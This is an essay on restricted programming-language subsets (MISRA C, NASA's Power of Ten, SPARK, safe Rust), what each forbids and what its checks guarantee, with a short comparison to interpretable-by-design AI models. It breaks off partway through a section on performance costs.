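# What Restricted Programming Languages Suggest About Demand for Understandable AI

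## Restricted languages and the question they raise for AI

A restricted subset is a programming language with some features forbidden to make programs easier to check. For example, a car company might let its programmers write in C but forbid functions that call themselves and `goto` statements that jump backwards. The result is still ordinary C that any C compiler will accept. The restrictions improve the program's analysability, which is how well a tool or a person can establish how it behaves without running every case.

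Some industries routinely restrict the programming languages they use. In November 1994 MISRA, a British motor-industry project, advised makers of vehicle software to consider a restricted subset "to aid clarity, assist verification and facilitate static analysis". *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) traces the rulebook now called MISRA C to that sentence. The rulebook has since spread well beyond cars. SPARK, a subset of the language Ada built for mathematical proof, also limits what programmers can write so that code is easier to check, as does Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects most unsafe uses of memory. Safety standards for cars, railways, aircraft, medical devices and industrial equipment all require or recommend language subsets in some form. Many programmers who are not bound by such standards have rejected subsets.

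The case for voluntarily giving up parts of a working programming language starts from a limit on what any program checker can achieve.

### What no checker can do

Static analysis checks a program by examining its text, without running it. Testing, the usual alternative, covers only the cases somebody thought to try. The textbook *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) gives a short C program full of memory errors, all inside a branch that runs only when the program's argument count is exactly 42. A tester would have to try that exact number to trigger the errors, and the widely used compiler gcc reports nothing, even with its standard warnings switched on. A static analyser can examine the branch without running it.

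But this kind of reasoning has a proven limit. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the text alone, such as whether a program contains three if-statements, which a tool can answer easily.

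*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) begins with termination. Suppose a function `halts(P, I)` always reports correctly whether program P, run on input I, eventually stops. A second program could then take any program P, call `halts(P, P)`, and loop forever if the answer is yes but stop if the answer is no. When this second program is run on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns yes and stops if `halts` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

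Perfect detection is also impossible for other properties, such as division by zero. Any program can be altered so that its existing divisions are harmless and it divides by zero just before each exit. The altered program divides by zero exactly when the original terminates, so a perfect detector of division by zero would also be a perfect detector of termination, which is impossible. Similar alterations rule out perfect detectors for buffer overflows, bad pointers and unreachable code. Møller and Schwartzbach show that even among programs that always stop, no analyser can decide which ones may fail.

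A tool can add a third answer, "don't know". Its makers can show that answer as a warning, which produces false alarms, or suppress it, which lets some errors go unreported. Some tools have both problems. The right choice depends on how the tool will be used. A team looking for bugs in a working product will tolerate missed errors but soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. A team that must show that a braking system is free of some class of error needs the uncertain cases reported, because otherwise the absence of a warning doesn't show that the error is absent.

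Another option is to restrict which programs people write, since Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs. Recursion, for example, occurs when a function calls itself directly or through others. Whether a C program ever recurses is undecidable because the call may sit in code that never runs, and because C permits calls through pointers whose target becomes clear only at run time. A rule can avoid both problems by counting every call in the text, reachable or not, and forbidding calls through pointers. A tool can then graph which functions call which and determine exactly whether the graph contains a loop.

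Every program that passes the check is free of recursion. Some harmless programs fail, and programmers must rewrite them. No tool can always determine how a program will behave, so the programmers instead follow a stricter rule about the program's text that a tool can check.

Real subsets make this exchange only in part. Of the 158 rules that Bagnara and colleagues counted in the amended 2012 edition of MISRA C, 37 are undecidable. They attribute this to a conflict between preventing the bad event and getting programmers to accept the rule, since programmers resent rules that catch harmless code. They think the rule-writers often conceded too much, and that many of the 37 have stricter, decidable versions that would inconvenience programmers only slightly.

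### Undefined behaviour and memory-safety bugs

C needs subsetting more than most languages, and for reasons bound up with its success. It runs on almost any processor and produces fast code without hidden costs. It manages this partly by leaving things unsettled. Undefined behaviour is an operation for which the language standard sets no result, so the compiler may do anything. One line is enough to show the effect:

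`if (x + 100 < x) return;`

Here `x` is a signed integer, meaning it can be negative, and the programmer wants to catch overflow. On most hardware, adding 100 to a number near the machine's maximum wraps round to a negative value, and the function should stop when that happens. But the C standard does not define the result of signed overflow, so the compiler may assume it never occurs. Under that assumption, `x + 100` is never less than `x` and the test is always false, so the compiler can leave the safety check out of the compiled program even though it is in the source code.

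Compilers commonly do this. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) tested that comparison on twelve C compilers and found that eight removed it, two of them at the lowest optimisation setting. The paper also estimated that, of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, 40% included code that a compiler could silently delete in this way. Such a deletion turned a mild defect in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, into one an attacker could exploit. A programmer had used a pointer one line before testing whether it was null. The compiler gcc inferred from the first use that the pointer could not be null, and removed the test.

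Compiler writers defend undefined behaviour on the grounds that fixing a result for every such case would require extra machine instructions, such as bounds checks on memory accesses, and many optimisations depend on leaving these out. Still, for anyone trying to understand a program, undefined behaviour is worse than an ordinary mistake, because the program's text no longer reliably shows what the machine will do.

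A memory-safety bug is an error in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Suppose a program reserves 100 bytes for a name and then copies in 120. The last 20 overwrite whatever follows in memory, which might be another customer's data or an address that controls what the program does next. Another common form is using a block of memory after releasing it. The C standard does not require run-time checks that would stop either error.

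Attackers value these bugs, and the NSA warns in *Software Memory Safety* (2023) that exploiting them can let an intruder crash a program at will, among other things. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), a Google engineering report, uses 70% as the industry's benchmark for the share of security vulnerabilities that are memory-safety bugs. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, says in its alert *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) that the most comprehensive remedy is to adopt languages that prevent such bugs by construction. The NSA recommends the same languages but concedes that they do not give absolute protection.

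### Readable, checkable, proved

People who argue for restrictions tend to promise "understandable" code, which can mean several things. Code is readable when a competent colleague can follow it in a reasonable time. It is checkable, with respect to some question, when a tool can settle that question. It is proved to have a property when somebody has established that the property holds in every possible run. People confuse these qualities because code often has more than one of them, but it can have one without another.

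Code that is easy to read can be very hard to analyse. A schoolchild can read a loop that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture, posed in 1937, is that this loop stops for every starting number. By 2020, according to Møller and Schwartzbach, every starting number up to 2<sup>68</sup> had been checked, but there was still no proof.

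The reverse also happens, and it matters more in practice. One MISRA C rule forbids reading a local variable before the program has given it a value. A sophisticated analyser can confirm that a program follows this rule even when the assignments are scattered across branches nested inside complicated loops. Bagnara and colleagues argue that relying on such an analyser follows the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. Reviewers must still check that each variable starts with the *correct* value, and if that takes more than 30 seconds or a minute per variable, the code is too hard to review. Bagnara and colleagues prefer a cruder check that accepts only simple patterns, which rejects more programs but leaves ones that a person can follow.

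A proof covers only the property somebody stated. A program that provably never divides by zero may still compute the wrong dose of a drug. Some properties, such as never following a null pointer, make sense for almost any program, but others can be stated only after someone has written down what the particular program is for. Using a safer subset of a language does not supply that specification, and Bagnara, Barr and Hill (2020) state in *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* that using one does not guarantee correctness. They defend the practice as a help to analysis tools and human reviewers.

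### The same choice in AI

A trained AI model also runs on a computer, but nobody wrote its working parts. Training sets them, often as billions of numbers with no labels. There are two broad ways to make such a model understandable, and they differ in timing.

A model is interpretable by design if its developers constrain its structure or training so that people can read how it reaches its outputs. The additive model is the plainest case. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

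F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each function depends on one input only. If the model predicts house prices, f₀ is a baseline, f₁ might be the amount that floor area adds and f₂ the amount that the building's age takes away. Anyone can plot each function as a curve and add up the contributions for a given house. The explanation and the calculation are the same thing.

After-the-fact interpretation means explaining an ordinary model that its developers trained without such constraints. Suppose they train a large neural network on the same house sales. Tools such as LIME and SHAP then vary inputs such as floor area and age, and use the changes in the predicted price to estimate how much each input mattered. The estimate may be useful, but it comes from outside the model and can misdescribe how the network arrived at the price. Gao and colleagues use a causal test to separate the two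 approaches. A method counts as interpretable by design if the parts that people read are part of the computation that produces the output, so that altering them directly alters the answer.

Like a restricted programming language, the additive model gains legibility by forbidding something, in this case any effect that depends on two inputs jointly. After-the-fact tools are more like an analyser for unrestricted C, which has to approximate because the language leaves the programmer free. The analogy has limits. Neural networks are hard to read because they have so many parts with no obvious meaning, not because of Rice's theorem, since a single pass through a typical network is a fixed, finite calculation. Interpretability by design is also mostly a claim about readability, and a model that people can read does not come with a proof that it will behave as intended.

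The interpretability cost is the extra compute or lost capability that comes from making a model interpretable by design. Gao and colleagues describe a history in which transparent models lacked the power for complex language tasks, though they judge that recent designs have narrowed the gap. Even a modest interpretability cost is a problem for a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, because its competitors need not bear it. This raises the question of who would pay for understandability, and why. Customers might pay for it if they value it and can tell whether they are getting it. A regulator might require all developers to bear the cost at the same time. Or developers might bear it voluntarily because an understandable model is cheaper to repair.

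Software firms have faced each of these situations, and for decades they have had their own money at stake in how they responded. Carmakers and their suppliers adopted MISRA C from 1998 onward. The Linux kernel's developers, who have no regulator over them, would until recently have "vehemently rejected" comparable restrictions, in the words of Bagnara and colleagues, who saw that resistance softening by 2022. Two of those three authors sit on MISRA working groups and may be inclined to see such a shift, but they cite publicly documented signs of it, namely the kernel community's interest in Rust and in compiler options that initialise variables automatically. Because this history includes both adopters and refusers, we can ask what differed between them, which we cannot do with AI developers' statements about how much they value interpretability.

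The answers may not carry over to AI. An engineer who gives up recursion loses some convenience but can usually still ship the same product, while a developer who gives up the tangled internal structure of an ordinary neural network may end up with a weaker model. If so, AI companies would be less willing to restrict their models than carmakers are to restrict their use of C, perhaps much less.

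## What four disciplines forbid and what each ban buys

Many programs receive messages that begin with their own length. In C, a function that copies such a message into a buffer needs only two statements:

```c
void copy_message(uint8_t *dst, const uint8_t *src)
{
    size_t n = src[0];
    memcpy(dst, src + 1, n);
}
```

The first byte of `src` holds the length, from 0 to 255. The library function `memcpy` then copies that many of the following bytes to `dst`. This works while senders are honest and the buffer is large enough, but the sender chooses the length byte. If it is 200 and the buffer holds 100 bytes, the function writes 100 bytes past the buffer's end. If it is 200 and only 20 bytes follow it, the function also copies 180 bytes of whatever lies next to the message in memory, which the program may later send to a stranger. The C standard also leaves the behavior of `memcpy` undefined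 when source and destination overlap, and nothing here stops a caller from passing overlapping pointers.

An ordinary C compiler accepts the function. MISRA C, the Power of Ten, SPARK and Rust all guard against its dangers, but to very different degrees.

### MISRA C

Ford and Land Rover were separately writing rules for C in vehicles when they noticed the duplication and agreed to publish jointly through MISRA. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, seven main authors from five member organisations wrote the first edition, published in 1998 after more than 30 people in eight countries had commented on a draft. The 2004 edition extended the rules to other industries and, according to MISRA's history of the rulebook, made a checking tool mandatory.

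The current edition, MISRA C:2025, appeared in March 2025 and probably has 223 guidelines. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025*, from a maker of analysis software, lists 223, but *What Developers Need to Know About MISRA C:2025* (2025), from Perforce, another vendor, gives 225, up from 221 in the previous edition. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025), from a company whose technical specialist chairs the MISRA C working group, describes four additions and two deletions, which would bring the previous edition's 221 to 223.

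Many of MISRA C's guidelines guard against accidental mistakes. It bans octal constants because C treats a number that starts with zero as octal, so `052` means 42. It also requires braces around the body of every loop and `if`, so that a line added later cannot fall outside by accident. Other guidelines ban whole features, including recursion and dynamic memory allocation (requesting memory while the program runs). One bans all undefined behaviour, which is very hard to check.

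Each guideline is mandatory, required or advisory. A program that claims compliance must follow all 22 mandatory guidelines without exception. It must also follow the 154 required ones, unless the team files a formal deviation. Bagnara and colleagues explain that a team should document where it departs from the 47 advisory ones but needs no formal deviation. A project may apply stricter categories, for instance by treating an advisory guideline as required. MISRA itself sometimes loosens the list. Perforce reports that the 2025 edition "disapplies" a controversial rule that each function should have only one exit point, though a team can reinstate it.

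MISRA also classifies its guidelines by what a tool can check. A guideline is a rule if the source code alone is enough to judge compliance, and a directive if judging it also requires something else, such as a design document. Of the 223 guidelines in the SciTools list, 22 are directives. MISRA labels each rule decidable if compliance depends only on things fixed at compile time, such as variable types, and undecidable if it depends on what happens at run time, such as a variable's value or whether execution reaches a certain line.

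The message copier runs into guidelines of every kind:

- An advisory rule discourages adding to a pointer, as in `src + 1`. The programmer can write `&src[1]` instead, which means the same thing.
- A required rule forbids ignoring a function's return value. `memcpy` returns a pointer that nobody here needs, so the programmer writes `(void)` in front of the call to show that the omission is deliberate.
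- Two required directives demand checks on values that come from outside the program and on values passed to library functions. The length byte is both.
- A mandatory rule says that the size passed to functions such as `memcpy` must be appropriate, and another forbids copying an object onto one that overlaps it.

A tool can check the pointer addition and the return value with certainty because both are visible in the source code, but neither causes the overflow. The rules that would prevent the overflow depend on the length byte's value and the buffer's size at runtime, so a tool can only estimate whether the code complies. In its compliance document, MISRA (2020) acknowledges that no analysis tool will ever be perfect.

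To meet the directives, the programmer has to change the function's parameters, because a C pointer carries no record of how much memory lies behind it:

```c
bool copy_message(uint8_t *dst, size_t dst_size,
                  const uint8_t *src, size_t src_size)
{
    bool ok = false;
    if (src_size > 0U) {
        size_t n = src[0];
        if ((n > 0U) && (n <= dst_size) && (n < src_size)) {
            (void)memcpy(dst, &src[1], n);
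            ok = true;
        }
    }
    return ok;
}
```

The comparison with `src_size` is strict because the length byte takes up one place. This version is much better, but it relies on every caller to pass the true sizes. If someone shrinks a buffer from 256 bytes to 128 and forgets to update a call elsewhere, the overflow returns. That call now breaks the mandatory rule about sizes, although the code of `copy_message` still complies. A tool that analyses the whole program may or may not catch this.

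MISRA allows approved exceptions to some of its rules, called deviations. HORIBA MIRA's *Language subsets and MISRA C* (2020), a set of slides from the engineering firm that published MISRA's 2020 compliance document, describes two kinds. One covers a class of circumstances across a project, such as code that accesses hardware. The other covers a single place in a single file, for example where timing requirements leave no alternative. Suppose a supplier's network driver delivers each message in newly allocated memory, which breaks a required rule. The team can keep the driver if somebody with authority approves a deviation record. LDRA's *Five practical tips for MISRA compliance* lists the record's contents, including the guideline violated, the justification and the circumstances. A deviation can't cover passing a wrong size to `memcpy`, because the rule against that is mandatory.

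The value of a compliance claim therefore varies, since two products may both be "MISRA compliant" with quite different numbers of exceptions. MISRA leaves the acceptance criteria to be negotiated between the organisation that orders the software and the one that writes it. It requires a credible claim to state which guidelines the project applied, how effectively it enforced them and how far it deviated from them. It also acknowledges that rewriting old code with a good record just to make it comply can introduce more risk than it removes.

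### The Power of Ten

Gerard Holzmann, who led the Laboratory for Reliable Software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), thought that long rulebooks were failing. As Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, complained, most coding guidelines held well over 100 rules, rarely allowed thorough checking by tools, and had little effect on the code that people actually wrote. He proposed ten rules that a programmer could remember and a machine could check:

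1. Use only simple control flow, with no `goto`, no jumps out of one function into another, and no recursion.
2. Give every loop a fixed upper bound that a tool can prove.
3. Allocate no memory after the program has started up.
4. Keep each function to one printed page, or about 60 lines.
5. Write at least two assertions per function on average. An assertion is a test for something that should never happen.
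6. Declare each variable in the smallest scope that works.
7. Check the return value of every function that has one, and check parameters inside every function.
8. Use the preprocessor, which rewrites the program's text before compilation, only to include header files and define simple macros.
9. Follow at most one pointer at a time, and never call a function through a pointer.
10. Compile with every warning switched on from the first day, run a static analyser daily, and leave no warnings.

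Some of these rules are ordinary good habits with easily understood reasons. Under rule 8, for example, Holzmann points out that ten switches that include or exclude code at compile time can produce 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, versions of a program, all of which would need testing. The more specific purpose of rules 1, 2, 3 and 9 is to let a tool calculate limits on the resources the program will use.

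Take the stack, the region of memory where each running function keeps its local variables. A function's share exists only until the function returns. Suppose `main` needs 200 bytes and calls `receive`, which needs 300 and calls `copy_message`, which needs 50. Suppose `main` also calls `log`, which needs 400 and calls nothing. The path through `receive` needs 550 bytes and the path through `log` needs 600, so 600 bytes are enough for every possible run. In general,

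stack(f) = frame(f) + the largest stack(g) among the functions g that f calls,

where frame(f) is the function's own share. A tool starts with the functions that call nothing and works upwards. If f can call itself, stack(f) appears on both sides of its own equation, and the tool would need to know how many times the function will call itself, which may depend on the input. Calls through pointers cause a different difficulty, since the tool may not know which functions belong in the calculation.

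Loop bounds do the same for running time. A loop that runs at most 10 times and contains another that runs at most 255 times executes the inner body at most 2,550 times. When the number of repetitions varies, as when a program follows a chain of records, Holzmann tells programmers to add a counter with a maximum. If the loop passes the maximum, an assertion fails and the function returns an error. A few loops, such as the one that schedules an operating system's tasks, are meant to run forever. For these, he requires instead that a tool be able to prove the loop never ends.

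Banning memory allocation after start-up lets engineers calculate the most memory a program can ever use, which is the stack bound plus the fixed amount of other memory claimed at start-up. The ban also prevents common mistakes, such as using memory after releasing it, or forgetting to release it and slowly running out, which could happen to a spacecraft months into a mission, far from anyone who could restart it.

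These limits are strong guarantees, but they don't cover the fault in the message copier. Suppose the programmer replaces `memcpy` with a loop that copies one byte at a time. Because the length is stored in a single byte, a tool can prove that the loop runs at most 255 times, so the loop satisfies the second rule. It still overflows a 100-byte buffer whenever the length is greater than 100.

Other rules in the ten deal with the overflow less directly. The seventh requires the function to check the length and each caller to check whether the copy succeeded. Assertions give a second chance to catch a bad value, and Holzmann does not count an assertion that a tool can prove will never fail, so programmers can't use such assertions to meet the quota. The third rule forces the team to choose a maximum message size in advance, and a fixed-size buffer is much easier to analyse automatically. If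 the analyser still warns about the copy, the tenth rule requires the programmer to rewrite the code, even if the warning is wrong. Holzmann's reason is that programmers have often dismissed a warning as false and learned much later that it was correct.

JPL (2009) then expanded the ten rules into an institution-wide standard by combining them with the 2004 edition of MISRA C and new rules for programs that run several tasks at once. The standard has 31 rules of its own, and 120 at the strictest level, which includes the remaining MISRA rules. Short functions and the limits on pointers became preferences, and the permitted number of pointer steps rose from one to two, but the core rules on recursion, loop bounds and memory allocation stayed compulsory.

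JPL is stricter than MISRA about exceptions to compulsory rules. A project that wants one must submit a written waiver request with substantial evidence, and software experts from elsewhere in the laboratory decide. The project's leader can't approve it. Under MISRA, the customer and the supplier can agree on exceptions between themselves, and both may want to ship on time.

### SPARK

SPARK's developers, who began in 1987, took Ada and removed the features that made mathematical proof impossible or too laborious. The bans depend on what the prover can handle rather than on anyone's opinion of good style. AdaCore, which maintains the tools, writes in *Language Restrictions*, part of its user's guide, that it expects to relax some of the restrictions as proof technology improves.

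The most important ban concerns aliasing, where two names refer to the same piece of memory. Suppose a procedure with parameters A and B sets A to 5, sets B to 0, and then divides by A. If a caller passes the same variable for both, setting B to 0 also sets A to 0, and the division fails. To account for this, a tool would have to check after every assignment which other variables might have changed. SPARK forbids any aliasing that could interfere in this way, so the tool can treat each assignment as changing only the variable it names.

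Pointers exist to create aliases, so SPARK permits them only under an ownership policy. If X points to some memory and the program executes `Y := X`, Y becomes the owner and the program can no longer read or write that memory through X. GNATprove, the checking tool, rejects any later attempt to do so and reports the line where ownership moved. SPARK also requires ordinary functions to have no side effects and to finish, and it bans backward `goto` statements because they create loops that the prover cannot easily identify.

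Once the code is inside the subset, GNATprove analyses it in two ways. One is flow analysis, which traces how data can move through the program without considering actual values. It finds variables that the program might read before setting them, and it checks each procedure against its declared inputs and outputs. In the message copier, a programmer would naturally mark the destination buffer as `out`, Ada's label for a parameter that the procedure fills in. SPARK requires a procedure to fill an `out` parameter completely, and a 20-byte message does not fill a 100-byte buffer, so flow analysis flags the copier. The programmer can blank the remaining bytes or use the label `in out`, which requires the caller to initialise the whole buffer first. Either fix prevents anyone from later reading stale data from the unused part.

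Proof is the other kind of analysis, and it does consider values. It relies on contracts, which are conditions that programmers attach to a procedure. A precondition must hold when the procedure starts, and a postcondition must hold when it finishes. The message copier could have this one:

```ada
procedure Copy_Message (Dst : in out Bytes; Src : in Bytes)
  with Pre => Src'Length > 0
    and then Natural (Src (Src'First)) < Src'Length
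    and then Natural (Src (Src'First)) <= Dst'Length;
```

The expression `Src (Src'First)` is the length byte. Ada arrays carry their own bounds, so `Src'Length` is the array's real length rather than a number the caller supplied. The precondition requires that the message is not empty, that it contains as many bytes as the length byte specifies, and that they fit.

GNATprove then has to show that the copy never reaches outside either array. Suppose both arrays are numbered from 1, the length byte is n, the source has length L and the destination has length D. The payload starts at position 2, so the procedure reads no further than position n + 1. The precondition gives n < L, and since these are whole numbers, n + 1 ≤ L. The procedure writes no further than position n, and the precondition gives n ≤ D. Both accesses are therefore within bounds for every possible message, including ones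 no tester would think of. On a real program, automatic provers prove thousands of small facts like this.

The proof so far assumes the precondition, so GNATprove must also prove that it holds wherever the program calls the procedure. The message comes from a network and could contain anything. If the caller passes it on unchecked, GNATprove reports that the precondition might fail. The proof succeeds if the caller first tests the length with an `if`. The MISRA directive on external values requires the same test, but it relies on the team to notice that the value is external and to judge whether the test is adequate. In SPARK, GNATprove can't complete the proof if the test is missing or wrong.

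AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* arranges these guarantees into five levels, each of which includes the ones below it.

| Level | What the tools establish | For the message copier |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset | The tools can analyse it |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data and no interference between parameters | Nobody reads unfilled parts of the buffer, and source and destination are separate |
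| Silver | No run-time errors | The copy stays inside both arrays |
| Gold | Chosen key properties hold | For example, the destination starts with the exact payload |
| Platinum | The code meets a complete specification | Every outcome is as specified, including what happens to the rest of the buffer |

Silver rules out memory errors in the copier, but it would still pass a version that copied the right number of bytes from the wrong place. If the programmer started copying at `Src'First` rather than one position later, the result would include the length byte and omit the last byte of the message. Every access would be within bounds, so only a postcondition that describes the correct result would expose the mistake.

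Few projects reach Platinum, the highest level. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard et al., 2019) describes the practice at Altran UK, an engineering company whose predecessors created SPARK. Altran treats Silver as the default even for its least critical software, and adds Gold where a particular property is very important and hard to test, such as a lift never moving with its doors open. It considers Platinum only for the most critical systems. One program can mix levels. In SHOLIS, a system for helicopter operations on naval ships, Altran proved the most critical parts against a complete specification, but proved only that the less critical parts were free of run-time errors.

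SPARK also allows exceptions to its checks. A marker called `SPARK_Mode` shows which parts of a program the tools should analyse, and the rest can be ordinary Ada. Programmers can tell GNATprove to skip the proof of a particular procedure, or write a justification for a warning they believe to be false. AdaCore's advice is nearly the opposite of Holzmann's. It warns against "pleasing the tools" by changing a program only to reduce the number of messages, and prefers a written justification. This is partly because flow analysis ignores values, so it sometimes flags code that is clear to a reader, and rewriting that code to avoid the message would make it worse. But a reader has to trust the judgment of whoever wrote the justification, which wouldn't be necessary if the code satisfied the tool.

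### Rust

Safe Rust has a narrower goal than SPARK. Its compiler is meant to ensure that failures cannot corrupt memory, not to prove that a program will never fail. It does this for every program, without requiring the programmer to write contracts.

The central idea is ownership. Suppose a program receives a message and stores it in a variable called `a`.

1. The variable `a` owns the message. Every value in Rust has exactly one owner at a time.
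2. The program executes `let b = a;`. Ownership moves to `b`, and the compiler rejects any later line that uses `a`.
3. The block of code containing `b` ends. The message has no owner any more, so the program releases its memory at that point.

The programmer never writes the instruction to release the memory, so nobody can forget it. Only one variable owned the message, so the program can't release it twice. And because the compiler rejects any use of `a`, the program can't use that name to reach memory that has been released.

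Ownership alone would make functions awkward to use, because passing a message to one would mean giving it away. Rust therefore lets a function borrow a value through a reference. A shared reference, written `&`, allows only reading, while a mutable reference, written `&mut`, also allows writing. A value may have any number of shared references or a single mutable one, but never both at once. The compiler also rejects any reference that could outlast the value it refers to. It checks all this before the program runs, so ownership itself does not slow the program down. Aalto University's *Safety and Efficiency with Rust* contrasts this with languages that clean up memory while the program runs.

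The message copier in Rust is as short as the original:

```rust
fn copy_message(dst: &mut [u8], src: &[u8]) {
    let n = src[0] as usize;
    dst[..n].copy_from_slice(&src[1..n + 1]);
}
```

The type `[u8]` is a slice, a run of bytes, and a reference to a slice carries its length along with its address, so no caller can supply a false length in safe code. Rust's borrowing rule also prevents overlapping copies. The compiler rejects `copy_message(&mut buffer, &buffer)` because the call would need a mutable and a shared reference to the same memory at once. MISRA C has a mandatory rule against overlapping copies too, but tools can check it only approximately.

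But the compiler accepts this function even though the code never checks the length byte. If the byte is 200 and the buffer holds 100, the program checks the range when it reaches the last line and panics, meaning that it stops in an orderly way, without overwriting anything or leaking neighbouring data. An attacker who can send messages can still make it stop repeatedly. Ordinary Ada behaves similarly, with a run-time check that raises an error. SPARK's Silver level goes further and requires proof beforehand that the check can never fail. A crash and restart may be acceptable for a web server, but for a flight-control computer it might be as bad as the overflow.

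Rust's escape hatch is the unsafe block. Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter of the language's official book, gives two reasons for having one. The compiler rejects any program that it can't establish to be safe, which includes some harmless ones, and hardware is inherently unsafe, so that nobody could write an operating system without going around the rules. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, a programmer can do five extra things:

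- follow a raw pointer, which is like a pointer in C and comes with no guarantees;
- call a function that is itself marked unsafe;
- read or change a global variable that other parts of the program can change;
- declare that a type meets certain promises that the compiler can't verify;
- read a union, a piece of memory that may hold any of several types.

Everything else stays in force. The compiler still checks ordinary references inside the block.

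With these powers a programmer can recreate the original C function:

```rust
// SAFETY: n is within both slices, and they do not overlap
unsafe {
    std::ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(src.as_ptr().add(1), dst.as_mut_ptr(), n);
}
```

The compiler accepts this whether or not the comment is true. By convention, programmers write the comment to explain why the operation is safe, much as a MISRA deviation record justifies a deviation, but nobody has to approve it unless the team requires approval.

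The usual advice is to keep unsafe blocks small and wrap them in functions that are safe to call. The book's example is `split_at_mut`, a standard library function that divides a slice into two parts so that a program can change both. This is harmless because the parts never overlap, but the compiler rejects the obvious version for making two mutable references to the same slice. The library's version checks that the dividing point lies within the slice, panics if it doesn't, and then uses raw pointers in an unsafe block. Thousands of programs can call the function without containing any unsafe code themselves, but they all depend on that block being correct. Bugs have turned up in the library's unsafe code despite audits.

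According to the same chapter, any memory-safety error must lie within an unsafe block, but this slightly overstates the guarantee. The block in the unsafe copier above depends on `n`, which an ordinary line calculated earlier. If that line is wrong, the memory error happens inside the block, but the mistake that caused it is outside. A reviewer therefore has to read the block and whatever supplies its values, which is still far less than the whole program.

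### Lowering risk and removing a class of error

A checker is sound for a class of error if no program that passes it can contain an error of that class. A sound checker may also reject programs that have no such error. Most of the rules in MISRA C and the Power of Ten don't provide this guarantee. Putting braces around every loop body makes one kind of slip less likely, and checking parameters catches many bad values. But a program can pass a good tool's checks for every rule and still overflow a buffer, because the tool relies partly on guesswork.

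SPARK's Silver level and safe Rust do provide such guarantees. In code that GNATprove has fully proved, no message can make the copier access anything outside its arrays. In safe Rust, no message can make it corrupt memory. The guarantees cover different errors, since a panic counts as a failure in SPARK but is an acceptable way to prevent memory corruption in Rust.

A short list of rules for C gives one assurance that a proof in SPARK does not. The rules ban recursion, which a tool can enforce with certainty, and require loop bounds and fixed memory. Together, these restrictions prevent a program from running out of stack or memory. SPARK's proof does not cover that failure. AdaCore lists Storage_Error, which Ada raises when memory runs out, as the exception to its guarantee against run-time errors. A team that wants both assurances has to apply these restrictions as well as prove its code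 in SPARK.

Every guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the check does not examine. In a draft annex on SPARK, ISO/IEC (2010) noted that claims of soundness depend on assumptions, such as that memory is reliable and compiled code is correct. A sound method can also fail in practice because of a bug in the tool that implements it. GNATprove's guarantees do not cover procedures that programmers have told it to skip. Rust's guarantees depend on the compiler, on the unsafe code in every library the program uses, and on any C code the program calls. A Rust program that calls the original C version of `copy_message` still has the overflow.

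MISRA C also needs a trusted base, but provides less in return. MISRA describes the compiler and the analyser as "trusted" processes, and noted in 2020 that no formal scheme existed for validating them. It suggests that teams write a set of small files, each breaking one guideline, and check whether the analyser reports each violation. The test is sensible, but passing it shows only that the tool finds easy violations.

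The escape hatches differ in the same way. A MISRA deviation record lists the places where a team knowingly broke a rule. It omits violations that neither the team nor its tool noticed, so someone looking for a buffer overflow still has to suspect the entire program. In Rust, that person can search for `unsafe` and start there.

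## What the restrictions cost in speed, labour and training

Restricting its programming language can cost a firm money in four ways. Its programs may run slower, and its programmers may take longer to write them. It has to train people and buy tools. If it already has a product, it may also have to convert the old code. Slower programs and slower writing cost money for as long as the restrictions last. Training and conversion are mostly one-off expenses, and they make up most of the switching cost, which is the price of moving people, tools and existing code to the new rules.

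### Slower programs

Many restrictions don't slow a program down. For example, a tool enforces MISRA C's ban on recursion by checking the source code, so the program does no extra work when it runs. A bounds check, like the one that keeps Rust's message copier from overflowing its buffer, does add work, because it is a comparison that C doesn't make. A program that handles a lot of data may make that comparison billions of times.

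Bounds checks slow most software only slightly. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average slowdown of 0.30% across the company's server systems, including performance-critical parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube, after it switched on the checks in its C++ standard library, which supplies common data structures such as resizable arrays.

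A rule without exceptions would probably have slowed Google's programs more. Google exempted a very small number of components, and its engineers kept unchecked accesses in a handful of places where speed mattered most, after reviewing each one for safety. The checks also cover only the library's own data structures, so C-style pointers remain unchecked. At Google's scale, even a 0.30% slowdown required what it called a "substantial commitment of computing resources". Herb Sutter, a longtime leader of the C++ standards effort, reports that Apple has also deployed the hardened library and that the C++26 standard includes a hardened library.

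The checks take little time, partly because compilers delete those they can prove redundant. Modern processors also avoid much of the delay from the rest by predicting the result of each comparison and continuing to work before it is known. Working programs almost never go out of bounds, so the prediction is nearly always right. *The Case for Writing Network Drivers in High-Level Programming Languages* (2019) compares versions of one network driver in several languages. The Rust version achieved more than 90% of the C version's performance when the processor was the bottleneck, and the processor's predictions were wrong 0.2% to 0.3% of the time.

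Bounds checks can slow a program considerably when they prevent the compiler from making another optimisation. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (Davis, Pai and Palit, 2026) compares 12 C programs with Rust translations on one AMD and one Intel server processor. The C and Rust compilers used the same optimiser at the same high setting, and each result is the average of three runs. The researchers also built the Rust programs with a modified compiler that omits bounds checks. The table gives some of the Rust programs' running times as multiples of the C programs' times.

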